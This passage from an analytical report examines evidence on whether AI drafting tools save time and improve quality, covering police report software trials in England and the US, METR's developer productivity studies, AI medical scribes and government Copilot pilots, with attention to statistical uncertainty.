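The evaluation gives a combined total of 18.5 minutes but doesn't break it down. The total is consistent with about 11% of cases being investigations, which is also the share of calls that needed a statement. Most cases in the average therefore involved no crime, and a case that led to an investigation took nearly an hour longer with ADA. Although the draft arrived quickly, most of the added time came after the call, when officers were waiting for, checking and correcting the documents.

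Officers completed an average of 2.4 to 3.7 cases per shift, so Walley and Glasspoole-Bird estimated that ADA would add 43 to 67 minutes to a shift. The news site DESIblitz reported a claim that ADA would save officers an hour a day.

The 18.5-minute figure is much less certain than it looks. Nobody assigned cases to ADA at random, so officers may have used it on harder ones. ADA was used on only a small number of calls, and the evaluators received average times rather than individual ones, so they could not calculate a confidence interval. They also suggested that the longer calls might reflect more careful questioning. The users were still learning the tool and recording its errors for the developer, which may have added to the paperwork. The data are reasonable evidence that ADA was slowing this team down, but they don't show reliably by how much.

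For the same reasons, the pilot offers only weak support for a perception-performance gap. Most users thought ADA was faster and the process data suggested it was slower, but there were only three users. They may also have been thinking of the simple cases where it worked best, and the officer with dyslexia may well have saved time even if the team did not.

Some of the extra work fell on other people, or on the same officers later. If a case goes to court, the police have to disclose that earlier versions of the transcript and statement exist. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expected this to add at least three documents per case, which officers would have to list for prosecutors and, if asked, redact and hand over. Interviewees also described a second check of the statements that was missing from the official process maps. The 18.5-minute figure excludes all of this, as well as the work of developing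 ADA, which had taken the equivalent of two full-time officers.

All these results concern version 1. The constabulary had paused its use by the time of the evaluation, between December 2024 and March 2025. Officers had asked for version 2 to let them check names, places and times before the software wrote anything, which could prevent some of the most laborious corrections. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird thought the new version might perform much better and supported further testing. The Open University said more reports would follow as the tool improved, but its project page lists only the 2025 evaluation.

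### When officers notice the lost time

Police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One free for 90 days and stopped in late November 2024. Deputy Chief Gina Burington told the city's Assembly that the department had hoped for significant time savings and did not find them (Early, 2024, *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports*). Reviewing the drafts cut into the time officers saved on writing, and they also had to add whatever they had seen but not said aloud.

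Techdirt later wrote that the department had cited "zero time savings". Burington's account was less absolute and is consistent with a saving too small to justify buying the tool. Early's article gives no timings, so it is unclear whether Anchorage timed its report writing or asked its officers. The department wanted to like the product and had a free trial, but still decided against it. Burington said the department was open to trying AI again as the technology improved.

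In Lafayette, the complaints about Form One were blunter. "I know it doesn't save me time", one officer wrote in an email that Techdirt quotes. In other emails, people reported that it got names and licence plates wrong even when someone had said them clearly on the recording. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access, implying that the finished product would be better. People tend to email about software when it annoys them, so the emails don't show what share of the department agreed.

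These officers were in a better position to judge than Manchester's. Anyone would notice a 30-second form taking three minutes. An extra two and a half minutes on a 43-minute report would add only about 6%, which would be hard to notice given the ordinary variation between reports. Form One's mistakes were also easy to recognise, because an officer who has just typed a correct licence plate over a wrong one knows what the tool got wrong and how long the fix took.

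The effect on a long narrative is harder to judge, because the tool visibly removes the work of starting from a blank page but adds work that is spread over many small corrections.

### No independent confirmation in 2026

The vendors' claims have changed less than the technology. According to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026), Axon still claimed on its website in October 2026 that Draft One halves report-writing time. In the same article, Mike Collier, assistant police chief in Portage, Michigan, said the tool was saving his department hours. He gave no measurements, and hours saved across a department could mean a few minutes per officer.

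No independent pilot published in 2026 appears to have measured a time saving from an AI tool for police reports. A research summary published by the ACLU says there is "not a single independent evaluation" that supports vendors' claims to police departments. The ACLU campaigns against these tools, but others with less of a stake have reached similar conclusions. Fradella and White reported in December 2026 that studies find no time saving. The Federation of American Scientists, which wants the US Justice Department to fund proper testing, considers the benefits "poorly understood".

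However, this research consists mainly of two studies, in Manchester and Hertfordshire, and both tested software from 2024. Hundreds of departments have bought such tools since, but most lack the money or expertise to run a trial, so a real saving in 2026 could easily go unmeasured. Newer models might also have helped in Hertfordshire, where most of the lost time went to paperwork.

Newer evidence may come from England. According to the Essex *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2026), Essex Police had by June been testing Draft One on material that officers produce themselves, not on witness statements. The next step was to test it in live conditions.

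## Quality: can supervisors tell whether an AI-assisted report is better?

A tool that saves no time might still be worth buying if it made reports better. Axon promises both faster and better reports, and Manchester's supervisors believed the reports they were getting were better. Whether they were right depends on what "better" means, because a report can improve in one respect and get worse in another.

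### What a good report has to do

| Aspect of quality | What it means | What someone needs in order to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Spelling, punctuation and sentences are correct | The report alone |
| Readability | Its readers can follow it easily | The report, and some idea of who will read it |
| Completeness | It includes everything relevant that the officer learned | The recording, and the officer's memory of what the camera missed |
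| Accuracy | Its statements are true, and it gives witnesses' accounts faithfully | The recording and other evidence |
| Usefulness in court | Prosecutors can base a charge on it and the officer can testify from it | What happens later in the case |

A sergeant reviewing reports at a desk often has only the report itself, which makes grammar easy to judge and accuracy hard.

Even readability has little to do with whether a report is right. A common measure, the Flesch Reading Ease score, depends only on the length of sentences and words:

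score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, higher scores mean easier text. "He took her phone and hung up" scores 115, while "The suspect confiscated the victim's telephone and terminated the call" scores 27. But "He dropped her phone and hung up" also scores 115, though it describes a different act.

A well-written report can still be incomplete, and what it needs to include depends on the type of incident. On the RTI International podcast, Quinn described a cheat sheet he once made for officers taking stolen-car reports, because he thought 10 to 20 percent of those reports were false. Officers were to ask whether the owner could account for the keys, was behind on the payments or had recently changed insurance. If they didn't ask, the owner would have three or four days to work on the story before a detective picked up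 the case.

Quinn also wanted reports to distinguish what an officer saw from what somebody said. "The man had a knife" and "the neighbour said the man had a knife" are both grammatical, but they are very different evidence. Officers also need to record signs that a person may be lying, such as sweating or looking around.

### How polish can pass for accuracy

In August 2024, an Oklahoma City police sergeant named Gilbert told a reporter that an AI-drafted report was better than he could have written. He called it "100% accurate" and said it "flowed better" (Fortune, 2024). The draft included another officer's mention of the colour of the suspects' car, which Gilbert didn't remember hearing.

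That detail made the report more complete, which counts in the tool's favour. But Gilbert could not confirm from memory that the report was entirely accurate, because unless he replayed the recording, he could tell only that the colour sounded right.

People tend to find statements more believable when they are easy to take in, a quality psychologists call "processing fluency". Polished writing may also discourage checking. Anthony Berghammer, a data scientist at RTI International, said on the podcast that someone who sees a report that "reads better than anything I could write" may decide that skimming is enough.

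Research on other kinds of AI writing has also found that polished text can lack substance. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to using AI in science, calls the central failure of AI-written papers "unsupported persuasion", meaning fluent, well-organised text without enough evidence. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compared AI-drafted situation reports on disasters with professional ones. For Cyclone Idai, the AI drafts covered the expected topics about as fully as the professional reports did. But for Idai and two hurricanes, exact matching found only 5–11% of the same day's official figures in the drafts. The drafts also gave their own date and issuing organisation less often than the professional reports did.

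General quality ratings in that study did not reflect how complete a report was. An AI model produced those ratings, so they don't prove that human readers would make the same mistake. The study does show that a draft can have all the right headings and still lack the facts that belong under them. A blind review is needed to find out whether police supervisors notice missing facts in a polished report.

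### A blind test with 92 supervisors

Adams and colleagues reported such a test in 2026. They recruited 92 reviewers of sergeant rank or above, who had been approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. The reviewers made 354 evaluations of 80 reports, or about four per reviewer and four or five per report. According to the ACLU, officers had drafted 20 of the 80 reports with Draft One.

The reports came from a randomised controlled trial, presumably Manchester's, in which case the software dates from 2024. The team calls the trial triple-blind, which usually means that the participants, the staff running the study and the people analysing the data don't know which group is which.

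| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Could reviewers tell which reports used AI? | No better than a coin flip |
| Did overall quality differ? | No detectable difference |
| Did any single rating differ significantly? | Accuracy was lower for AI reports (p = .038) |
| Which way did the six ratings point? | AI reports were lower on all six (p = .031) |
| How often did reviewers approve a report? | About 22% of the time in both groups |
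| Did the text itself differ? | AI reports were more complex and harder to read |

The team measured detection by AUC, the chance that reviewers would rate a randomly chosen AI report as more likely to be AI-assisted than a randomly chosen conventional one. The AUC was 0.50, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. If the evaluations were spread evenly over the reports, about 89 concerned AI reports, and the margin of error is roughly 0.07 either way. So the reviewers as a group had little or no ability to spot AI reports.

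Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Study Reveals AI Police Reports Undermine Accuracy* (2026) reported that none of the officers could reliably tell the reports apart, but four reports are too few to show whether a particular officer could. If 92 people guessed by flipping coins, about six would get all four right.

The result is still bad news for any department that relies on sergeants to notice undeclared AI use. The reviewers had two decades of experience on average, and it didn't help them. An article on the policing site Police1 describes being ready to recognise AI writing as part of a core requirement of a supervisor's job. Adams and colleagues point out that departments ask supervisors to catch bad reports, whether a person or AI wrote them, rather than to detect AI.

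The readability results make it less clear that fluency misled the reviewers. The AI text was polished, but as in Hertfordshire, it had longer words and was harder to read. The supervisors' ratings didn't vary with readability, whether the team measured it with the Flesch score or by how rare the letters were, as in Scrabble. If polish had swayed the reviewers, they should also have given the AI reports higher marks overall. They didn't, although polish could have hidden a larger fall in quality.

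### How strong is the accuracy result?

Adams told the ACLU that the estimated effect would move a report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th on perceived accuracy. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, that is a drop of 0.36 standard deviations, and a p-value of .038 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.70. The AI report could therefore fall only to the 49th percentile, a drop nobody would notice, or as far as the 24th.

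The p-value means that if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance 3.8% of the time. But the team tested six ratings, which gave chance six opportunities. With six unrelated ratings and no real differences, at least one would have a p-value below .05 about 26% of the time. The simplest correction (Bonferroni's) multiplies the p-value by the number of tests:

.038 × 6 = .23

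The corrected p-value of .23 is far from significant, but the correction is too harsh because the ratings were probably correlated. A fair figure lies somewhere between the uncorrected .038 and .23. The team would not have needed a correction if it had named accuracy in advance as its main outcome, and it had good reason to, since accuracy matters more than grammar in a police report.

Adams and colleagues also rely on the fact that all six ratings were lower for AI reports. If each rating were an independent coin toss, the chance of all six landing the same way would be:

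2 × (½)⁶ = .031

The six estimates were not independent, because the same reviewers gave all six ratings to the same reports. A reviewer who dislikes a report will often mark it down on everything. If each pair of estimates had a correlation of 0.5, all six would be in the same direction about 29% of the time by chance. If they were perfectly correlated, they would always agree, and together would provide no more evidence than a single estimate.

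The result of the sign test also depends on how many ratings it includes. The ACLU lists only five: clarity, completeness, grammar, accuracy and utility. Five out of five would give a p-value of .063, just short of significance. The sixth rating may be an overall score, which would depend heavily on the other five.

Twenty AI reports is a small sample, however many people read them. Even if 16 of the 20 were as good as the conventional reports, four poor ones could account for the whole difference. More reviewers would give a better estimate of how good those 20 reports were, but only more AI reports could show whether they were typical.

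Even a very precise result would have shown only how accurate the reports seemed. A reviewer who hasn't seen the footage can notice contradictions, gaps in the sequence of events and implausible claims, but can't tell that a witness said the opposite of what was reported. AI reports might have scored lower because they contained more mistakes, or because their wording sounded less like an officer who had been there. Equal scores wouldn't have shown that the two kinds of report were equally accurate.

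The experiment gives good evidence that these supervisors couldn't recognise AI-assisted reports, and no evidence that the tool improved the reports. It suggests that the tool made reports less accurate, but the experiment needs repeating with more reports, including some written with current software.

### Did the supervisors see the problem or miss it?

The ACLU and the research team draw nearly opposite lessons from these results. The ACLU thinks the experiment shows that AI's authoritative style doesn't fool experienced police managers. The managers didn't know which reports used AI, so prejudice against the technology can't explain the lower accuracy ratings, and they seem to have noticed that something was wrong.

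Adams and colleagues emphasise that supervisors rated AI-assisted reports as less complete, yet approved them as often as the others. The team argues that the tool is bound to leave out what nobody said aloud, because it works only from a transcript, and that the supervisors failed to act on this gap. The team also faults the supervisors for ignoring the more complex language, since many people who have to read police reports are not specialists.

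The two readings are partly compatible, since a supervisor can sense that a report is weaker and still decide that it is good enough. But both depend on the reviewers having noticed a real difference. If the lower ratings were due to chance, the reviewers neither detected a weakness in the AI reports nor knowingly accepted one.

Reviewers turned down about 78% of the AI reports they evaluated and about 78% of the others, so the team's phrase "approve them anyway" does not mean that reviewers approved most AI reports. With only about 89 evaluations of AI reports, the true approval rates could differ by around ten percentage points, so reviewers may have been somewhat stricter or somewhat more lenient with AI reports.

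The argument about transcripts is stronger for drafts than for signed reports, because officers can add details missing from the transcript before they sign. How much signed reports still leave out is an empirical question that a supervisor can't answer by reading them. If nobody wrote down that the suspect was sweating, for example, nothing in the report will show that this detail is missing.

For that reason, the team's interpretation is the more useful warning for a police chief, even though the statistical evidence for it is weak. The ACLU may be right that experienced managers have good instincts about reports, but there is no sign in the approval rates that those instincts kept weaker AI reports out of the system.

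### Why Manchester's supervisors may have seen an improvement

Manchester's supervisors, who could tell which officers had the tool, saw an improvement that the blind reviewers did not. Expectation may explain some of the difference, though not necessarily all of it, since supervisors who had heard that the tool produced better reports might have seen the improvement they expected.

The two groups also answered different questions. The Manchester survey collected general impressions after six weeks, whereas the reviewers scored particular reports. A sergeant who knows an officer's usual writing can see that it has improved from poor to passable, but an outside reviewer sees only the passable report. If the tool mainly helped a few weak writers, their own sergeants would notice, but an average score over 20 reports might hardly change.

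*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) used a design that could isolate the effect of expectation. The researchers randomly divided readers of the same collection of articles into two groups and told only one group whether and how the writers had used AI. A police version would give identical reports to two groups of sergeants, but it would need different ratings because the original asked about originality, creativity and emotional authenticity, which a prosecutor does not look for.

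Until someone runs that study, the blind ratings deserve more weight than the Manchester supervisors' opinion on whether the reports were better. The supervisors' opinion is stronger evidence that they liked reading the reports.

### Axon's own blind study

Axon ran a blind comparison before the Manchester trial began, and the results favoured the company. In *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, 24 outside experts in law enforcement, criminal law, and equity and inclusion rated 118 narratives. Officers had written 59 without Draft One, and had edited and submitted Draft One's drafts for the other 59. Two experts scored each narrative from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent).

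| Rating | Officer only | Draft One | Difference | p-value, where significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 | +0.10 | |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 | +0.01 | |
| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 | +0.01 | |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 | +0.23 | .033 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 | +0.30 | .019 |

The largest gain was in coherence, which Axon defined to include grammar, spelling and professionalism. Language models are good at these, so the result is believable. Axon thought officers often make mistakes in these areas because they write under stress and in a hurry.

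These p-values have the same weakness as the one for accuracy in the later experiment. The simplest correction for testing five ratings multiplies each p-value by five, which gives .095 and .17, so neither result remains significant. This is as much a reason for caution about Axon's findings as about the accuracy finding.

Axon also set a margin for treating Draft One narratives as no worse than officers' own: they could score up to 0.25 lower, apparently in points on the five-point scale. By that standard, the 0.23-point gain in terminology is too small to matter.

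The reviewers did not rate accuracy, so a narrative that got the facts wrong in neutral, well-organised prose could have scored 5 on every measure except perhaps completeness. Axon also did not assign the tool at random. It took narratives of 150 to 1,200 words about selected types of incident from customers who had agreed to share data. Matching the narratives in this way may not have removed every difference between the incidents, or between the officers who used Draft One and those who did not.

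*Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* probably describes the same study as Axon does and therefore doesn't provide independent support. Its double-blind comparison involved 113 pairs of reports and the same five aspects of quality, and Axon also gives 113 as the number of ratings behind each of its averages. If the studies are the same, the drafting system in the paper was Draft One or an early version of it.

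Axon's strongest statistical result was that Draft One narratives used fewer "very active" words for suspects' actions, such as "run" as opposed to "walk" (p = .007). Axon suggested that this wording might better protect a suspect's right to be presumed innocent. That would be a benefit if officers tend to exaggerate, but "walked" is an error if the suspect did run, and the only way to tell which word is right is to check the footage.

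Axon's *Examining Quality and Bias* (2024) describes something closer to an accuracy check. In internal tests on 382 sample reports, the company measured whether each narrative was consistent with its transcript and contained all the relevant facts. Axon reported no significant differences between races on these measures, but it did not say how often the narratives were inconsistent or incomplete.

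### Errors that came to light

In Heber City, Utah, a body camera recorded Disney's *The Princess and the Frog* playing on a television during a police call, and the AI-drafted report said the officer had turned into a frog. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) says the story spread around the world in January 2026 and that FOX 13 News had traced the report to Draft One. Sergeant Rick Keel said the incident taught the department to correct AI-generated reports. Heber City kept using AI but added more review.

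Fradella and White recount a more serious example from Australia. ABC News reported in October 2026 that police had tried Draft One on a past case. According to the draft, a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but the officer who reviewed the footage said the woman had said there were "no threats or anything like that".

Any sergeant would reject a report with the frog error, but a supervisor reading the Australian draft would have had no reason to doubt the threat, because threats are common in such cases and the sentence made sense. That error could also have influenced a decision to arrest or charge someone. SmarterArticles gives a hypothetical error that would be even harder to spot, in which a suspect reaches "toward" his waistband but is reported as reaching "into" it.

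These cases prove that the software can make such mistakes, and the Australian one suggests that newer versions still do, but they don't show how often. Nobody knows how many drafts contained similar errors that no one noticed, and the errors that make the news are likely to be unusually funny or alarming. Gilbert's report, which included a detail he had forgotten, is an anecdote in the software's favor. Officers also make mistakes when they write without AI, so even a reliable count of AI errors would need to be compared with a count of errors in unaided reports.

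People caught the error in both cases, but the Australian officers were testing the tool and had the footage to compare. An ordinary review by a supervisor with a queue of reports and no time to watch the recordings is a much weaker check.

To estimate the error rate, someone would have to draw reports at random and compare every important statement with the recording. If 300 randomly chosen reports contained no serious errors, the true rate would probably be below 1%, because the upper 95% limit after n clean reports is roughly 3 ÷ n. Checking against the transcript, as Axon did, is quicker but misses any errors made before the model started writing. For example, if the transcript included the film's dialogue, a report that an officer turned into a frog could match it.

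## Software, medicine and office work: does the gap recur?

Unlike in Manchester, programmers in METR's early-2025 trial estimated the percentage by which AI changed their working time, and the researchers measured that same percentage.

### Slower with AI, and sure of the opposite

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks were real bug fixes and new features that took two hours on average. The developers' main AI tool was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Far better models have since replaced both, so the trial is not a guide to current tools.

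| Who estimated the effect, and when | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, in advance | −38% |
| The developers, before each task | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

The developers believed the tools had cut their time by 20%, but the tools had increased it by 19%, a gap of 39 percentage points. If we treat their belief as exact, the interval around the measured increase puts the gap between 22 and 59 points. After months of using the tools, they had lowered their estimate only from 24% to 20%.

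A task that took 120 minutes by hand would have taken about 143 minutes with AI. A developer who believed that AI had saved 20% of the time would have to think the task would have taken 179 minutes by hand. As with the police reports, the error was probably in estimating how long the work would have taken without AI.

### A coin flip for every task

METR randomly assigned tasks rather than people, so each developer worked both with and without AI. The developers first listed their tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Because they had already fixed the list, they could not make AI look productive by splitting one job into three.

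The main analysis was:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI) + remainder

The variable AI equals 1 if the developer was allowed to use AI tools, and the percentage change in time is e^β − 1. A β of about 0.17 gives the 19% increase. The forecast accounts for task difficulty. By chance, the developers had expected the AI-allowed tasks to take slightly longer anyway, and without adjusting for the forecast the increase would have been 34%.

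The forecasts were useful for this purpose because they correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged how AI would change the time they took.

Because the developers reported their own times, Becker and colleagues checked them against screen recordings. Among tasks with usable recordings, the increase in time was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the developers' reports, so careless timekeeping doesn't explain the result.

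The team also labelled 143 hours of video in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible on screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI code took about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks, and waiting took another 4%. Together, these would take about 19 minutes of a 143-minute task.

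### Why they were slower

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found some evidence for five. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were big and old, averaging over a million lines of code. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. It also lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay for compatibility with older software.

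The fifth cause was over-optimism. Developers were free to work without AI on any task, so if they had known when it helped, having access to it should not have slowed them down on average. Unless they knowingly chose to work more slowly because it was more comfortable, they must have used AI on tasks where it made them slower. One developer said he had "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before starting again without it.

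AI did help with some tasks. A developer who had never worked with Git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when code is saved to a project, thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. That is also a guess about how long the work would have taken, but it fits the pattern that AI helped more with unfamiliar work.

The developers raised several of the objections to the trial. Some said taking part had led them to overuse AI. Developers who reported using it normally were still slower, though perhaps by less. Others said their tasks were shorter than usual because METR had asked them to break up anything longer than two hours.

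Lack of practice is another possible explanation, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second participant told the team he had misreported his experience and had over 100 hours. He had been slower with AI, and adding his tasks brought the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero, but two people are too few for a reliable estimate.

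AI may also have encouraged developers to do more on each task. With AI, they wrote 47% more code relative to the task's forecast length, although that difference could be due to chance (p = .16), and longer code isn't necessarily better. But developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed less than the others.

Sixteen developers is a small sample from which to generalise. The standard interval for the slowdown starts at only 2%, and one of the team's alternative methods, which allows for the chance selection of developers as well as tasks, gave a somewhat wider interval that may include zero. The evidence of a slowdown is therefore moderate. There is much better evidence of a gap between perceived and measured performance, because developers who believed AI saved them 20% of their time would have been wrong by 20 points even if it had made no difference.

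### The developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many were using agents, programs that carry out a whole coding task with little supervision. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

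Both intervals include zero. More seriously, METR thinks the figures probably understate the benefit, because more and more developers refused to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the refusals.

Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another finished none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to be done without AI.

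Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI cuts seven of them to 95 minutes and the other three to 20, an average saving of 27.5% across all ten. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

However, people hold back the tasks on which they *expect* AI to help most, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be very wrong. A blogger, TFD (2026), partly tested whether the developers' expectations were informative by reanalysing the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. The estimated speedup was 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Their expectations were therefore somewhat informative, and including the missing tasks would probably have raised the average. The 12% figure also suggests that developers still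 expected too much, at least on the tasks they were willing to submit.

Agents also made time savings harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. If a task would have taken 70 minutes by hand, and an agent takes 60 minutes with 10 minutes of the developer's attention, the developer could reasonably record either 60 minutes or 10. The saving is then either 10 minutes or 60.

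Mainly from conversations with these developers, METR believes that AI was speeding them up more in early 2026 than a year before. That is probably right, given how much the tools had improved, but the belief relies on developers' own impressions, which were misleading in the first trial. METR is now considering other study designs, including short, intensive experiments with better pay.

### Three times as fast, but less than three times as useful

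Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

The difference makes sense if AI changes which tasks people do. *Task Substitution and Uplift*, a note by METR (2026), distinguishes the speedup on old tasks, which people did before they had AI, from the speedup on new tasks, which they choose now that they have it. Under some simplifying assumptions:

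speedup on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ speedup on new tasks

In one of the note's examples, an engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and making code changes, with or without AI. Each document takes an hour, and each code change takes five hours by hand or one hour with AI.

| | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents per day | 4 | 4 |
| Code changes per day | 0.8 | 4 |

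The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, so the engineer is 1.67 times as fast on old tasks. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours by hand, so the engineer is three times as fast on new tasks. If the value of the work is √(documents × code changes), it rises from about 1.8 to 4, a factor of 2.24.

An engineer who says "I'm three times as fast" is therefore correct about the new tasks, which take 67% less time. The old tasks take only 40% less. A manager who compared the engineer's statement with a trial on old tasks would find a gap of 27 percentage points, even though nobody had misjudged anything.

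The value gain can be much smaller than in this example. METR imagines an academic who spends a tenth of the working week making websites with AI that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and the rest of it on unchanged work:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

This person is 3.9 times as fast by the new-task measure, and made some websites that did not previously seem worth making. METR calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks". Police officers could do the same if they began writing 800-word narratives of minor incidents because the added length took no extra effort.

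The inequality assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task. If they are too optimistic, they may shift time to work where AI slows them down, and then the three measures can even fall in a different order from the one it predicts. Substitution and error can also occur together, and a survey alone can't separate them.

METR gives reasons to suspect some error in its survey. Only about 2% of people who received an email invitation responded, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. Respondents should have given nearly the same answer to two of the value questions, but did not. METR also looked closely at seven people who gave at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

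METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more realistic or too cautious.

Anthropic's staff present a similar puzzle. The company reported that they merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated what this meant for their research output. If coding took half of their time before AI and nothing else changed, a standard economic model gives:

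8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

AI-written code may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers who had tasks both with and without AI allowed added roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use it, though this estimate was very uncertain. Allowing for that would lower the estimated increase in output to about 2 times. Kwa settled on about 2.5 times, stressing that others at METR disagreed, while the staff's median estimate was 4. Kwa's estimate excludes any help with work other than coding, so the staff's may be roughly right. If Kwa is right, though, AI more than doubled the staff's output, but the eightfold rise in code would still be a poor measure of the increase.

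### More code, but not clearly more software

The best evidence on ordinary companies comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which compares how much code companies wrote with how much work they finished. It used records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, comparing firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it late or not at all, before and after each adoption. Coding agents increased lines of code by 30% and submissions for review by 23%.

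The number of finished jobs rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. The data rule out a rise of more than 12%. An increase in the size of each job would have hidden a real gain, but Chen and Stratton found no sign that jobs had become larger.

The missing output seems to have been held up in code review, where a colleague checks a change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers asked for revisions more often. A programmer in such a firm could truthfully report writing code faster while the firm gained much less. But the firms did not adopt AI at random, and the records end in March 2026, before the current models were released.

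Evidence on newer models is narrower in scope. The research group Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce 7,524 changes to OpenAI's Codex software by hand. By those estimates, a small but growing share of contributors' days produced work that would have taken more than 24 hours by hand. These figures measure speedup on new tasks, which is likely to exceed the gain in value, and they depend on the models' estimates being accurate.

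METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that avoids substitution by giving everyone the same job, making a program for training AI models run faster. Each person had eight hours of active work time and used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with none. It does show how quickly measurements from early 2026, let alone early 2025, go out of date.

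In the most recent trial, Anthropic randomly gave 400 social scientists access to Claude Code, its coding agent, in March 2026 and followed them and a control group for six months. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers.

Six months is a short time to produce a research paper, so the extra projects may still lead to papers. The control group could also use AI, so the trial compared more AI use with less. In the group with access, 42% used it for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. Anthropic also found that researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents produced more research than those who had not, but more productive researchers may have adopted the tools sooner.

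### Doctors' notes

Medicine has the closest equivalent to Draft One. An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Medical record systems log how long doctors spend on notes, so researchers can check whether doctors save as much time as they report.

Liu and colleagues (2024) surveyed clinicians and analysed system logs at one American health system that had introduced Microsoft's DAX Copilot, an AI scribe. Of the clinicians with the scribe, 47% said they spent less time on records at home, compared with about 15% of those without it. The logs showed no significant gain in efficiency for the users as a group, although some kinds of user may have benefited.

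The 47% is almost the same as Manchester's 48%, but it is more informative because this study had a comparison group. About 15% of clinicians without the tool also reported an improvement, so only about 32 percentage points could be due to the tool. The scribes were not assigned at random, and the survey asked about time at home while the logs covered several kinds of work, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to.

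Randomised trials have found modest time savings. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to a control group that used neither. Nabla users spent 9.5% less time on each note than the control group, with a confidence interval from 1.8% to 17.2% less. DAX users spent 1.7% less, with an interval from 9.4% less to 5.9% more. Rotenstein and colleagues (2026) also report modest savings.

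If a note takes five minutes, a 9.5% cut saves about 29 seconds. A doctor could hardly notice that in a single consultation, but over 20 patients a day it adds up to a useful saving of nearly ten minutes. Doctors may also value a scribe because it lets them look at the patient instead of the screen, and one Hertfordshire officer valued a similar benefit. A survey question about time is a bad way to measure this real benefit.

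### Civil servants and scientists

The British government gave Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and other office programs, to 20,000 civil servants in late 2024. The civil servants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. The Government Digital Service published that figure in 2025, and it is based entirely on what users said.

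The Department for Business and Trade ran a pilot over roughly the same months and also watched staff do set tasks. Those with Copilot summarised documents faster and better, and wrote emails only very slightly faster. They made presentation slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse, and their data analysis in Excel was slower and less accurate. The department found no evidence that the time savings had made it more productive.

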